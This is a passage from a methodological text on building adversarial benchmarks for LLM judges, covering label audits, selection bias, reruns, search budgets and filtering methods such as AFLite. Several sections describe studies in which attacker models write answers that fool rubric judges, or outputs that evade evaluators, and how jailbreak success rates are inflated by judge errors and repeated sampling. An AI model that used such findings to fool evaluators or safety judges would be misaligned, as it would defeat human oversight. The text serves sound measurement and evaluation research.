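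Readers should rate the originals too, because some are already awkward. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) counted an edit as a loss of fluency only if the checking model rated the original as fluent and the edited text as non-fluent. The models had rated many unedited informal reviews as non-fluent.

If reviewers are fairly accurate, the four-out-of-five rule accepts most real errors and few harmless edits. An item with a real error that each reviewer recognises 90% of the time passes 92% of the time. A harmless edit that each reviewer wrongly calls an error 30% of the time passes 3% of the time. If the reviewers guess, 19% of items pass. These figures assume that reviewers decide independently, so they should record their first answers before discussing an item.

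### Wrong labels and ambiguous cases

A gold label is wrong if informed reviewers agree on a different verdict. For example, "28 had recovered" is not an error, even if the benchmark labels it as one. An item is ambiguous if informed reviewers still disagree after seeing the source and the description of the edit. One expert may call "Of 40 patients, 28 recovered" misleading, for instance, while another calls it merely incomplete.

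Reviewers can disagree at first about an item that has a clear label but is hard to read. For example, a reviewer who overlooked the word "enrolled" will usually change their mind when someone points to the passage about the 60 patients. AdvGLUE's workers gave one answer each and had no description of the edit, so its "split" items probably include both ambiguous items and clear ones that were hard to read.

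The builder can correct a wrong label or remove the item. If an edit turns out to be harmless, the easiest correction is to move it to the neutral set. But the target judge accepted every selected item, so each one moved counts as a correct acceptance and artificially lowers the judge's false alarm rate. It is safer to delete mislabelled items from the selected set and relabel only those in the control set, which the judge's verdicts did not influence. Sometimes the original answer is wrong, as with the surface area that Zeng and colleagues corrected during their manual check of LLMBar.

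Ambiguous items should not count for or against any judge, because a sound judge could give either verdict. The builder can publish them separately with the share of experts who saw an error. If three of five experts flag "Of 40 patients" as an error, readers can compare that with the share of runs in which a judge flags it. Removing these items limits the benchmark to cases with clear answers, so a judge that does well may still handle borderline summaries badly.

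### Can models do the audit?

Expert review is slow, so builders often use language models to check the labels. Klein tested two such checkers while studying probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept from a language model's internal activity. Klein needed edits that changed one attribute of a text and left another alone, such as changing a review's opinion of a restaurant's food but not of its service. Each checker received the two versions of a text in random order, with no indication of which had been edited or what should have changed. An edit passed only if both checkers accepted it.

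Klein first compared the checkers with human labels on 529 pairs of restaurant reviews. In 89 pairs, the edit had not changed the intended opinion. Together the checkers rejected 84% of these failures, but also half of the edits labelled correct. Among the pairs that remained, 94% of the edits were correct, up from 83%. Some of the rejections of edits labelled correct may have been justified, because the checkers also assessed fluency and other changes in meaning, which the human labels didn't cover.

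If the same rates held for the 69 selected trial summaries, about three mislabelled items and 25 good ones would remain. About 12% of the remaining items would be mislabelled, three times the share after the audit in the worked example, and the benchmark would lose half of its good items. Even this may be optimistic, because the restaurant reviews had not been selected for being hard to judge.

Klein then planted known errors in edits that both checkers had accepted, using product reviews and short biographies. Each combination of error type and dataset had 50 test cases. The table shows the percentage of these cases that the checkers still accepted, with a range where several datasets had the same type of error.

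| Planted error | Accepted by the Qwen checker | Accepted by gpt-oss-120b | Accepted by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the same edit checked again | 88–98 | 92–98 | 86–94 |
| Opinion reversed | 8–16 | 12–14 | 6–8 |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 18 | 58–68 | 16–18 |
| Words garbled | 4–16 | 10–32 | 0–10 |
| Occupation changed | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Conflicting references to a person's gender | 34 | 52 | 18 |
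| Minor fact changed | 76–96 | 52–90 | 52–88 |

The checkers were reliable on large changes but poor on small ones. Many altered facts passed because Klein's rule allowed minor changes in meaning, and some of the alterations were trivial. A builder who used the same rule to validate neutral edits could easily let through a small but important change, such as replacing "completed" with "enrolled".

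A second checker helped a lot when the two made different mistakes. For conflicting references to gender, the Qwen model accepted 34% of the edits and gpt-oss-120b accepted 52%. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept the same edit 18% of the time (0.34 × 0.52), which is what Klein found. For reversed opinions, both accepted the same edit more often than independence would predict. But in most of these cases the planted label was itself doubtful, because the review was mixed and the planted phrase had changed only one aspect.

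Passing both checkers did not guarantee a good edit. Klein had two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, read 100 accepted edits of product reviews. Of the edits that added or removed a negation, the models rated 12% to 22% as wrong, but they agreed on only 73% of all items, and no person settled the disagreements.

### Separating the attacker, the judge and the verifier

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari et al., 2026) uses a verifier to check attacks on scoring rubrics. An attacker, Kimi-K2-Thinking, writes an answer meant to score highly on a rubric criterion while violating the criterion's purpose. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, scores the answer from 0 to 10. The verifier, Mistral-Large-3, then decides whether a high-scoring answer is a real violation, without knowing its score or the attack strategy. An attack succeeds only if it scores at least 7 and the verifier confirms the violation. The Verified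 Fool Rate is the share of attacks that meet both conditions.

This prevents the judge's approval from influencing the verifier, and the three models come from different companies. But when Roy and colleagues compared the verifier with the majority of three human annotators, its precision was only 72.7%, meaning that the majority rejected more than a quarter of the violations it confirmed. The Verified Fool Rate was 46.4% for the rubrics that the researchers' own method produced. If the same precision applied there, only about 34% of the attacks would be both confirmed and real. The true rate could be higher, because precision doesn't measure how many violations the verifier missed.

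According to the paper's appendix, the verifier is not told which rubric the attack targeted. This may keep the rubric's wording from influencing the verifier, but it also makes the purpose of a particular criterion harder to check.

### The same attacks, three different verdicts

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave the verifier a written answer key. The benchmark has 169 tasks in which the question calls for a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support. In one, the evidence includes no trials of whether ivermectin prevents COVID-19 infection, but the question requires a definite probability. A model-written rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", and an attacking answer with that figure scored 100. The honest answer, which explained that the evidence gave no such probability, scored 36.

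Each task has a certificate that lists what an honest answer must include and must not claim. A verifier, called the oracle, compares the attack with the certificate. The attack counts as successful if it scores at least as high as an honest reference answer and the oracle finds a violation.

To see how much the oracle mattered, Qin and colleagues took 45 attacks on tasks they had selected as difficult and kept everything else fixed, including the judge's scores. Only the model that served as the oracle changed:

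| Oracle, or rule for combining all three | Successful attacks out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 33% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 30 | 67% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 34 | 76% |
| All three find a violation | 15 | 33% |
| At least two find one | 28 | 62% |
| At least one finds one | 36 | 80% |

Each of these rates, seen alone, would give a very different impression of how easy the rubrics are to exploit. Variation between runs probably explains little of the gap. When Claude Opus 5 judged the attacks again under a slightly different setup, four of its 45 verdicts changed, but the total stayed at 15.

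In an earlier check, one of the benchmark's authors rated 40 answers without seeing the oracle's labels and agreed with Claude Opus on 38. This check did not reveal how much the choice of oracle mattered. The 40 answers did not include any of the 45 attacks, which nobody has rated by hand, so the experiment doesn't show which oracle is right.

Unanimous verdicts can be wrong too, because all three oracles read the same certificates. During construction, the researchers found that the certificate for a question about vitamin D allowed the answer "No, it does not reduce mortality", although the evidence was insufficient to settle the question. They corrected it, but a similar mistake that went unnoticed would affect every oracle's verdict. GPT-5.6-sol rejected three of the honest reference answers, and the researchers found that each had either left out something the certificate required or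 attributed a figure to the wrong source. A builder who trusted the answer key would have mistaken these rejections for false alarms.

### When the checker shares the judge's blind spots

Using the target judge as the checker is the most direct form of circularity. The judge accepted all 69 selected summaries, so if it gave the same verdicts again, it would mark them all as harmless. The audit would then remove the 49 summaries with real errors along with the 20 that were wrongly labelled, and the judge would appear to have no weakness.

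A different model can cause a milder version of this. Suppose the checker removes 90% of the harmless edits, but also overlooks 60% of the real errors that the judge missed, so those are removed too. About 20 of the 49 real errors would remain, alongside two mislabelled items. The mislabelled share would be 9% instead of 4%, and the deleted errors would be the ones that both models missed.

Overlap between the checker and the model that writes the edits has the opposite effect. If the editing model always treats changing "recovered" to "improved" as an error, it will probably confirm its own label, even where the report uses both words for the same outcome. The judge would then lose marks for a correct verdict. In the standard setup of Qin and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 is both the attacker and the oracle, although the paper calls the oracle independent. Replacing the attacker with GPT-5.5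 produced 15 successful attacks on the 45 tasks instead of 16, which suggests that this overlap had little effect on the total. But Claude Opus 5 remained the oracle, so the test could not reveal the oracle's own mistakes.

Using models from different companies reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A builder can measure the remaining risk by adding known cases to the audit, as Klein did. The most informative cases are errors that people have confirmed but the target judge missed, because a checker may do well on ordinary errors and still fail on these. The known cases should also include harmless edits, to measure the checker's false alarms.

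Models can still save reviewers some work. In the experiment with three oracles, the verdicts were unanimous for 24 of the 45 attacks and split for 21. A builder could send experts every split case and a random sample of the unanimous ones. If the experts found no wrong labels in a sample of 100, the error rate among all unanimous cases could still be as high as about 3%.

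## Separating real difficulty from the effect of selection

If a builder keeps only the edits that the target judge missed, the judge's miss rate on those edits is 100%, whether the judge is good or bad. To learn something about the judge, the builder has to find out why it missed these edits and whether it would miss them again.

### Four reasons for a miss

Suppose a builder has 1,020 edited trial summaries. The edit introduced a real error in 1,000 of them and was harmless in the other 20. The judge reads each summary once and accepts 120, including all 20 harmless ones. The table divides these 120 apparent misses by cause, using invented figures.

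| Cause | Apparent misses | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad label: the edit did no harm | 20 | Reviewers audit the items |
| Chance: the judge usually catches this error | 67 | The same judge reads the items again |
| Weakness peculiar to the target judge | 15 | Held-out judges catch the error |
| Error that is hard for any judge | 18 | Held-out judges miss it too |

The audit first removes the 20 harmless edits. The builder then reruns the target judge on the other 100 summaries, and the judge misses 33. A held-out judge that does equally well on the control set misses 18, so about 18 of the 33 repeated misses reflect errors that are hard for other judges too. The other 15 reflect a weakness of the target judge.

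These numbers apply to the group as a whole and can't be used to tell which individual items are hard. A judge with a 55% chance of missing an error will catch it in almost half of runs, so one catch doesn't prove the error is easy.

Running the judge again can't replace the audit, because a judge that rightly accepts a harmless edit will accept it every time. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found the same problem in image recognition. All 66 classifiers in one test disagreed with the official label on 1,892 of 50,000 photographs. This disagreement was very stable, as the classifiers gave the official label in only 0.7% of cases when shown eight new crops of each of these photographs. But according to people who had since relabelled the collection, 61% of the official labels in this group were wrong. Only 11% of these photographs were clearly hard ones, with a correct label, a single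 object and no classifier that recognised it.

### How many misses are due to chance

Let p be the probability that the judge misses a particular error in one run. Suppose that p is 0.05 for 900 of the 1,000 real errors and 0.55 for the other 100. In the first run, the judge misses on average

900 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.55 = 45 + 55 = 100 errors,

which is a miss rate of 10%. The builder keeps these 100. When the judge reads them again, it misses

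45 × 0.05 + 55 × 0.55 = 2.25 + 30.25 = 32.5 errors.

The miss rate has fallen from 100% to 32.5%, although neither the judge nor the items have changed. Almost half of the selected errors were easy ones that the judge happened to miss once.

The same calculation works for any pool. An error counts towards the second figure only if the judge misses it twice, which has probability p². Therefore

miss rate on a fresh run = mean of p² ÷ mean of p = 0.0325 ÷ 0.10 = 0.325.

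This equals the mean of p plus its variance divided by its mean, or 0.10 + 0.0225 ÷ 0.10. The fresh run therefore shows how much the errors differ in difficulty. If p were 0.10 for every error, the variance would be zero and the selected errors would be no harder than the rest, so the judge would miss 10% of them on a fresh run. It would miss all of them again if it always missed the same 100 errors and always caught the others.

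The next table applies stricter rules to the same pool:

| Misses required in a row | Errors kept out of 1,000 | Share with p = 0.55 | Miss rate on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control set) | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 100 | 55% | 33% |
| 2 | 33 | 93% | 52% |
| 3 | 17 | 99% | 55% |

Requiring a third miss adds little, because nearly all items left after two misses are already hard. It also makes the label problem worse. The 20 harmless edits pass every round, so their share of the unaudited items rises from 17% after one miss to 54% after three.

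### Evidence that some items are much less stable than others

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority verdict for the pair. Depending on the judge, 28% to 34% of pairs got the same verdict in all 50 runs, while for 28% of pairs more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. A single value of p for all items would therefore model these judges poorly.

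Those pairs contained no planted errors, and Yagubyan had chosen answers of similar quality. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so some of the changes reflect a preference for one position. Other judges seem more consistent when the order stays fixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that single verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6 matched its majority verdict on about 98% of MT-Bench items and 99% of items in JudgeBench, the set of answer pairs that Lai and colleagues made harder. For GLM-5, the figures were 97% and 92%.

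When a judge catches most errors, even a little instability can account for a large share of its misses. Suppose a judge always misses 30 of 1,000 errors and misses each of the other 970 with a probability of 2%. On average, it misses 30 + 19.4 = 49.4 errors in the first run, and on a fresh run it misses about 62% of those again. More than a third of the first misses were due to chance, because even a 2% miss rate adds up over 970 easy errors.

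When Rhodes reran PENUMBRA's two evaluators, 69% of their disagreements recurred, but they disagreed on only 1.6% of the texts they had agreed on the first time. Some of the original disagreements were therefore due to chance, but the texts with disagreements were still far more contentious than the others.

The fall can be much larger when each measurement rests on a few runs. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed a test of "skills", which are folders of instructions for coding agents. Each combination of agent and task had at most three runs with the skill and three without. Zhang and Long picked out combinations in which the skill seemed to do harm and checked them on runs they had held back. The average loss shrank from 56.2 percentage points to 9.9 (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8).

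Zhang and Long also tested what their analysis would find if the skill had no effect. One rule withheld the skill wherever the agent scored at least 80% without it. On the recorded runs, this seemed to raise scores by 2.9 points. They then shuffled the with-skill and without-skill labels at random, which removed any real effect, and the same rule seemed to raise scores by 4.5 points. On held-back runs, the gain was 0.1 points. A benchmark builder can run a similar check by simulating a judge that misses every error with the same probability, applying the selection rule to its verdicts, and measuring how hard the selected items appear.

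### Running the judge again

The verdicts used to select the items can't also be used to measure their difficulty. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain this with coins in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Someone flips a large pile of fair coins ten times each and keeps those that land heads every time. On the recorded flips, the kept coins look exactly like two-headed coins, so telling them apart requires new flips.

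Engstrom and colleagues studied ImageNet-v2, a set of photographs that other researchers had collected to replicate ImageNet's test set. Models scored 11.7 points lower on the new set. Its builders had tried to match the two sets on the share of annotators who accepted each photograph's label, but they had estimated that share from only about ten annotators per photograph. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new annotators, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for the noise in the original selection, 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

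For a judge, the remedy is to select items using one set of runs and report results from another. *Phantom Gains* (2026) chose problems for language models using eight runs, then measured them again with 128 independent runs. A benchmark can estimate the miss rate of a selected group with fewer runs. One fresh run on each of 100 selected items gives a standard error of at most five percentage points. Estimating the difficulty of each item takes many more runs. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

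The control set doesn't need a second run, because the judge's verdicts played no part in choosing its items. If the builder drops the items that the judge catches on the fresh run, that run becomes part of the selection. The remaining items again have a miss rate of 100%, so the builder needs another run to measure how hard they are.

A fresh run also has to make the judge evaluate the item again. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) ran nine judges three times on each item and at first found that 99.8% of the repeats were identical, character for character. The service that passed requests to the models had stored the first answers and was returning them. Anand noticed because each response carried an identifier. Without that check, the judges would have appeared almost perfectly consistent, and a benchmark builder relying on these repeats would have mistaken chance failures for real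 weaknesses.

Repeated runs at temperature zero are no better, because a verdict that never changes may still depend on how the prompt happens to be worded. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a pilot with 20 responses in which a judge's scores were identical across runs, which would have given a perfect reliability coefficient however bad the judge was. The paper therefore varies the phrasing of the scoring instructions. In Yagubyan's test, an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

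Rewording the prompt is a separate test from rerunning the original. If the judge misses "Of the 40 patients enrolled" under one wording and catches it under four others, the builder has found a weakness of that prompt. This is useful to a developer who uses the prompt, but it is only weak evidence about the model.

### How a larger budget raises the success rate

Researchers can also report how many answers the search succeeded on, meaning that the judge accepted at least one edited version. This figure depends heavily on the number of edits tried per answer. Suppose the search tries 20 edits per answer and the judge misses each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The judge then catches all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the search succeeds on about 88% of answers even though the judge catches 90% of edits.

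Both figures are correct. A single error has a 10% chance of getting past the judge, while someone who can try 20 versions has an 88% chance of finding one that does. The 88% figure matters if people or models can resubmit an answer until the judge accepts it, but it exaggerates the danger if the judge reads each answer only once.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a mix-up of this kind in research on drawing harmful answers from language models. One study reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, but the first figure came from the best of 392 responses per request and the second from a single response. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. They recommend repeated sampling without any special method as the baseline to beat. In their own test, sampling 50 responses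 to each unaltered request gave a success rate of 83% on one model. This is close to the 88% reported elsewhere for the best of several elaborate methods, although the two figures came from different judges.

Some answers are easier to damage unnoticed than others, so p usually varies between answers. The success rate after k edits is then

1 − mean of (1 − p)ᵏ.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses this formula for language models that get several attempts at a problem. The next table applies it to three pools in which the judge misses 10% of edits overall, and gives the percentage of answers on which the search succeeds.

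| Probability of a miss per edit | 1 edit | 5 edits | 20 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 for every answer | 10 | 41 | 88 | over 99.9 |
| 0.05 for 90% of answers, 0.55 for 10% | 10 | 30 | 68 | 99.5 |
| 1 for 10% of answers, 0 for the rest | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A curve of success against budget is therefore much more informative than its last point. The curve is flat in the third row because the judge has a fixed blind spot that the first edit reveals. It climbs steeply in the first row only because the search tries more edits. Running the judge again on the selected items also separates these cases. It would miss 10% of them again in the first row, 32.5% in the second if the builder selects after one edit, and all of them in the third.

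The builder can draw the curve from a single random search if it tries all 20 edits for every answer instead of stopping at the first success. If the judge missed two of an answer's 20 edits, the probability that a random five of them include at least one miss is 1 − C(18, 5) ÷ C(20, 5) = 45%, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k edits from n. Averaging this probability over all answers gives the curve's value at five edits. In a guided search, the order of the edits matters, so the builder has to record how many edits came before the first success.

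The curve predicts success at much larger budgets poorly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that success at large budgets depends on how many items have a probability of success close to zero. Trying 20 edits gives very little information about those items. If the share of answers without a success falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the budget, for example, ten times as many edits still leave about a third of those answers without one.

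A larger budget also makes it more likely that a harmless edit will count as a success. If 2% of edits are harmless, an answer with 20 edits has a 33% chance of including at least one, so the success rate needs the same audit as the selected items.

### Does feedback make the edits harder?

A guided search that succeeds on 90% of answers may do so mostly because it makes many attempts. It should be compared with a random search that uses the same answers, editing model, and number of edits and judge calls, but doesn't use earlier verdicts. The items from both searches should then be audited and rerun. If the guided search succeeds on 90% of answers and the random one on 88%, feedback from earlier verdicts has contributed little.

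Rhodes's comparison of search methods shows how much unequal budgets can distort results. Guided search at first seemed to have 1.69 or 2.25 times the coverage of direct prompting, depending on how coverage was counted, but Rhodes attributes most of this advantage to budget. With equal numbers of attacks, guided search covered 1.24 times as many combinations as direct prompting, where each combination consists of a rule, a way of breaking it and a separate condition within it. An unguided version of the search covered no more combinations than direct prompting did.

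An equal budget isn't enough if the two searches start from different levels. Rhodes found this in an experiment with the kind of self-evolving loop that PENUMBRA was meant to improve on. The loop ran for five rounds on eleven rules, with eight texts per rule in each round. A model wrote answers that broke the rules, and two evaluators tried to catch them. In one version of the loop, the writing model received the evaluators' reasoning so it could target their weaknesses.

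The feedback seemed to double the rate at which violations escaped, from 0.124 without it to 0.245 with it. But in the first round there was no feedback yet. Both versions of the loop were identical at that point, and the gap between them was already 0.119. Rhodes corrected for this by subtracting the gap in round one from the gap in the later rounds:

effect of feedback = gap in later rounds − gap in round one = −0.002.

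From the overall averages alone, guidance would look like a large success. Still, the experiment doesn't prove that feedback is useless. Rhodes gives a t-value (the effect divided by its standard error) of −0.02, which implies a standard error of about 0.1. The data are therefore compatible with a real gain or loss of 20 percentage points. Running both versions several times would narrow this range, and giving both the same texts in round one would remove the initial gap.

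The loop's second source of false progress was that it rewrote the evaluators' checklists between rounds for ten of the eleven rules. The changing standard made violations look harder to catch over time. When Rhodes judged all the texts by the round-one checklists, the detection rate rose across rounds from 86.7% to 93.1%, so the later violations were easier to catch. The rewritten checklists raised detection by 3.4 points, but they also raised the false alarm rate on compliant answers from 2.6% to 18.2%, so discrimination fell by about 12 points.

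For the trial summaries, the builder should freeze the judge's model, prompt and rubric for the whole search. If the judge changes, the builder can rerun one fixed version on the items from every round. The rerun shows whether the edits became harder or only the rubric changed.

### A Coin Flip for Safety: success rates that contain the judge's errors

The searches described so far tested the target judge's verdict. Research on the safety of language models often uses a judge instead to decide whether an attempt to draw out a harmful answer has succeeded. Any mistake the judge makes then affects the reported success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured this effect using 6,642 human labels.

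The outputs came from four open models and five attack methods. People rated each output from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully compliant with a harmful request), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. They labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired annotators for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the annotators' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts. They compared the human labels with the verdicts of four safety judges. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges' accuracy was often close to 50%, which is what guessing would give.

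These outputs were also selected. A fifth judge first screened everything the models wrote, and people labelled only the outputs it flagged as harmful. The researchers did this because most of the other outputs were obvious refusals, which would have used up the labelling budget. But this means the fifth judge had already misclassified every harmless output in the sample, and other judges may well make the same mistake. Without a control set of unflagged outputs, the near-random accuracy describes performance on difficult cases only.

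The screening suits the question of reported success, since only flagged outputs count as successes. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs (22%) as harmful, although its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs. The researchers corrected each reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people considered harmful. In the case they highlight, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the correction. It generated many outputs per request, which gave it many chances to produce a harmless text that the judge flagged by mistake.

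Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful outputs that the judge overlooked, so the corrected rates may be too low. Chouldechova and colleagues give the full relation for a single try per request:

reported rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

where t is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags and f is its false alarm rate. In their example, two systems both produce harmful outputs half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each. If t and f are 0.9 and 0.3 for one system and 0.76 and 0.16 for the other, the reported rates are 60% and 46%. The systems seem to differ in safety, but only the judge's errors differ.

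In a search for planted errors, the verifier can cause the same distortion. If the verifier wrongly confirms more harmless edits as errors from a guided search than from a random one, the guided search will look more successful. The builder should therefore measure the verifier's errors separately for each search method.

JudgeStressTest, one of two datasets released with *A Coin Flip for Safety*, contains 971 outputs that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. Chance could produce many such outputs, since at most one of four judges guessing independently would be right on 5 in 16 outputs. The researchers tested this by selecting outputs on which three judges were wrong and then running the fourth. One judge's accuracy fell from 59% overall to 30% on these outputs, and another's from 54% to 17%. If the judges had guessed independently, accuracy would not have fallen. The failures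 must have a common cause, but this test can't distinguish a weakness the judges share from an incorrect human label.

ReliableBench takes the opposite approach and keeps the 41 of 100 harmful requests on which the judges were most accurate. The judges' average accuracy on this subset was 70%, compared with 57% on all 100 according to the text, or 53% according to a figure caption. The researchers found that the subset was easier across different models and attacks, but they chose the 41 requests using the same labels they used to calculate the 70%. Some requests will have been included because the judges happened to do well on those outputs, so accuracy on newly labelled outputs would probably be lower.

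## Comparing several judges on selected items

Selected items put the target judge at a disadvantage in any comparison. Rerunning the target judge on them shows how many of its original misses were due to chance, but the items still reflect that judge's particular weaknesses. A developer who compares it with another judge on these items may therefore choose the worse one.

### Two judges and two winners

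Suppose judges A and B each miss 10% of the errors in a control set. The builder filters the same pool of errors twice, once against each judge, and then runs both judges again on both filtered sets. The table gives invented miss rates for each judge, in per cent.

| Judge | Control set | Items found against A | Items found against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 25 |
| B | 10 | 25 | 60 |

Whichever judge the items were found against, A or B, looks far worse than the other. With 200 items per set, each 35-point gap is more than seven standard errors, so a larger set would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. If the builder scores each judge only on the items found against the other, both miss 25% and the result is a tie, as in the control set.

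The tie is not a coincidence. Let p and q be the probabilities that A and B miss a particular error in one run. If the filter keeps an error after a single miss, then

B's miss rate on items found against A is the mean of pq divided by the mean of p, and A's miss rate on items found against B is the mean of pq divided by the mean of q.

These two rates have the same numerator, so their ratio equals the ratio of the judges' ordinary miss rates. If B missed 5% of unselected errors and A missed 10%, B's rate in this crossed comparison would be half of A's.

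The crossed comparison only works if both filters use the same pool and the same rule. Two guided searches produce different edits, and if the search against A is more effective, B is tested on harder items than A is. When the pool and rule are shared, the crossed comparison ranks the judges exactly as the control set would, but it also measures transfer. B misses 25% of the items found against A but only 10% of the control set, so part of the difficulty of those items carries over to B.

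Combining the two sets helps only if they contribute equally. With 300 items found against A and 100 found against B, A would miss 51% and B 34%.

### AFLite: filtering a test with 18 different models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the main experiment on this problem in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using language-understanding models rather than judges. Their "adversary model" corresponds to the target judge because it determines which test examples stay.

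They used four datasets. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The filter was AFLite, which Phang and colleagues adapted so that the test examples never influence the training of the classifiers that filter them. With their settings for MNLI, it works as follows:

1. Train the adversary model on 10% of the training examples.
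2. Use it to turn every example into a list of numbers, much like an embedding.
3. Draw 64 random subsets of 50,000 training examples each, and fit a simple classifier to the numbers in each subset.
4. Let every classifier predict the label of every test example.
5. Remove a test example if at least 75% of the classifiers predict its label correctly.
6. Remove up to 10,000 of the easiest training examples by the same measure and return to step 3. Stop when fewer than 10,000 are easy enough to remove, or when the training data has shrunk to a preset size.

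A simple classifier can succeed only if the answer is easy to predict from the adversary model's numbers, so the examples that remain are hard for that model in particular. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test examples.

Phang and colleagues repeated the procedure with 18 adversary models, ranging from about 18 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They then tested fully trained versions of the same 18 models on every filtered set and averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

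### What the filter did to scores and rankings

Filtering with stronger adversary models produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, the large DeBERTa v3 model. Guessing gives about 33%. The effect was smaller on the two common-sense datasets, where most models still scored far above chance.

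The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. On MNLI and SNLI, strong adversaries distorted it greatly. On the common-sense datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied. The weakest models improved slightly on three of the four datasets as the adversary became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest this may be because weak models rely on simple shortcuts. A weak adversary leaves in the examples on which those shortcuts fail, while a strong one removes many of them because it answers them correctly.

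They also compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the set filtered by its own base model, the pretrained model it was trained from. All but the weakest models fell several places, and none rose. The tested models were separately trained copies, so the penalty came from the shared base model rather than from one training run. A builder should therefore be wary of treating a judge as held out if it is only the target judge with a new prompt or some extra training.

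Stronger adversaries also selected examples on which people disagreed. The original datasets kept an example only if at least three of its five crowd workers agreed on the label, so agreement could not fall below 60%. The table shows the average agreement for some of the adversary models.

| Adversary model | Agreement on MNLI (%) | Agreement on SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (full test) | 88.5 | 88.1 |
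| Small MiniBERTa (weakest) | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| BERT-Base | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| Large DeBERTa v3 (strongest) | 73.2 | 73.2 |

Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining examples were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. If many are mislabelled, the new ranking partly favours models that make the same mistakes as the annotators.

### Distortion or noise?

The rankings may have changed by chance, rather than because each filter favours particular models. Phang and colleagues suggest that the strong adversaries leave mostly examples that no model can solve, so every model is close to guessing. On filtered MNLI, all 18 models scored between 35% and 45%, with an average gap of about 0.6 points between adjacent scores. On a test with 1,000 examples, a single score in this range has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

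Before filtering, the seven strongest models scored between 89.1% and 90.8% on the full MNLI test, so a fall of several places may reflect a very small change in relative performance. But noise would move models up as well as down, so it doesn't explain why none of the 18 rose when their own base model did the filtering.

A builder can test for noise by splitting the selected items at random into two halves and ranking the judges on each. If the two rankings disagree, there are too few items to rank the judges. If they agree with each other but not with the ranking on the control set, the selection has probably changed what the test measures.

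### ANLI and AdversarialQA: people searching against a model

Phang and colleagues also examined two datasets for which crowd workers had written examples that a particular model got wrong. ANLI has the same task as MNLI. Workers wrote its examples in three rounds, targeting BERT-Large in the first and RoBERTa-Large in the other two. For AdversarialQA, workers wrote questions about short passages, targeting BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large or the older model BiDAF.

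About half of the models scored at chance on ANLI's first round, and most did on the later rounds, apart from the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance on the rounds that people had written to fool it. A model that was only guessing would be right about a third of the time, so a lower score suggests that the writers had found examples on which RoBERTa-Large reliably picks the wrong answer.

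AdversarialQA gave broadly similar results. Stronger adversaries led to questions that were harder for every model, and there were signs that these questions were especially hard for the adversary itself, but nearly all models scored well above chance. Only two of the tested models had served as adversaries in either dataset, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

### A reversal between GPT-4o and Claude

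Phang and colleagues trained every model on the task itself, while most of today's judges are prompted chat models. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *JudgeBench* that the ranking can also reverse between prompted chat models. They asked GPT-4o hard questions several times each and kept those it answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Each test item pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. They later repeated the process with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly in both orders.

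| Judge | 350 pairs written by GPT-4o | 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | 44.8 |

Claude judges GPT-4o's pairs more accurately than GPT-4o does, and the reverse is true for Claude's pairs. Tan and colleagues selected the questions by how consistently a model answered them, not by its verdicts as a judge. The effect is similar to selecting by verdicts because a model's ability to answer questions is closely related to its ability to judge answers. On the GPT-4o set, GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude scored about 64% on both tasks.

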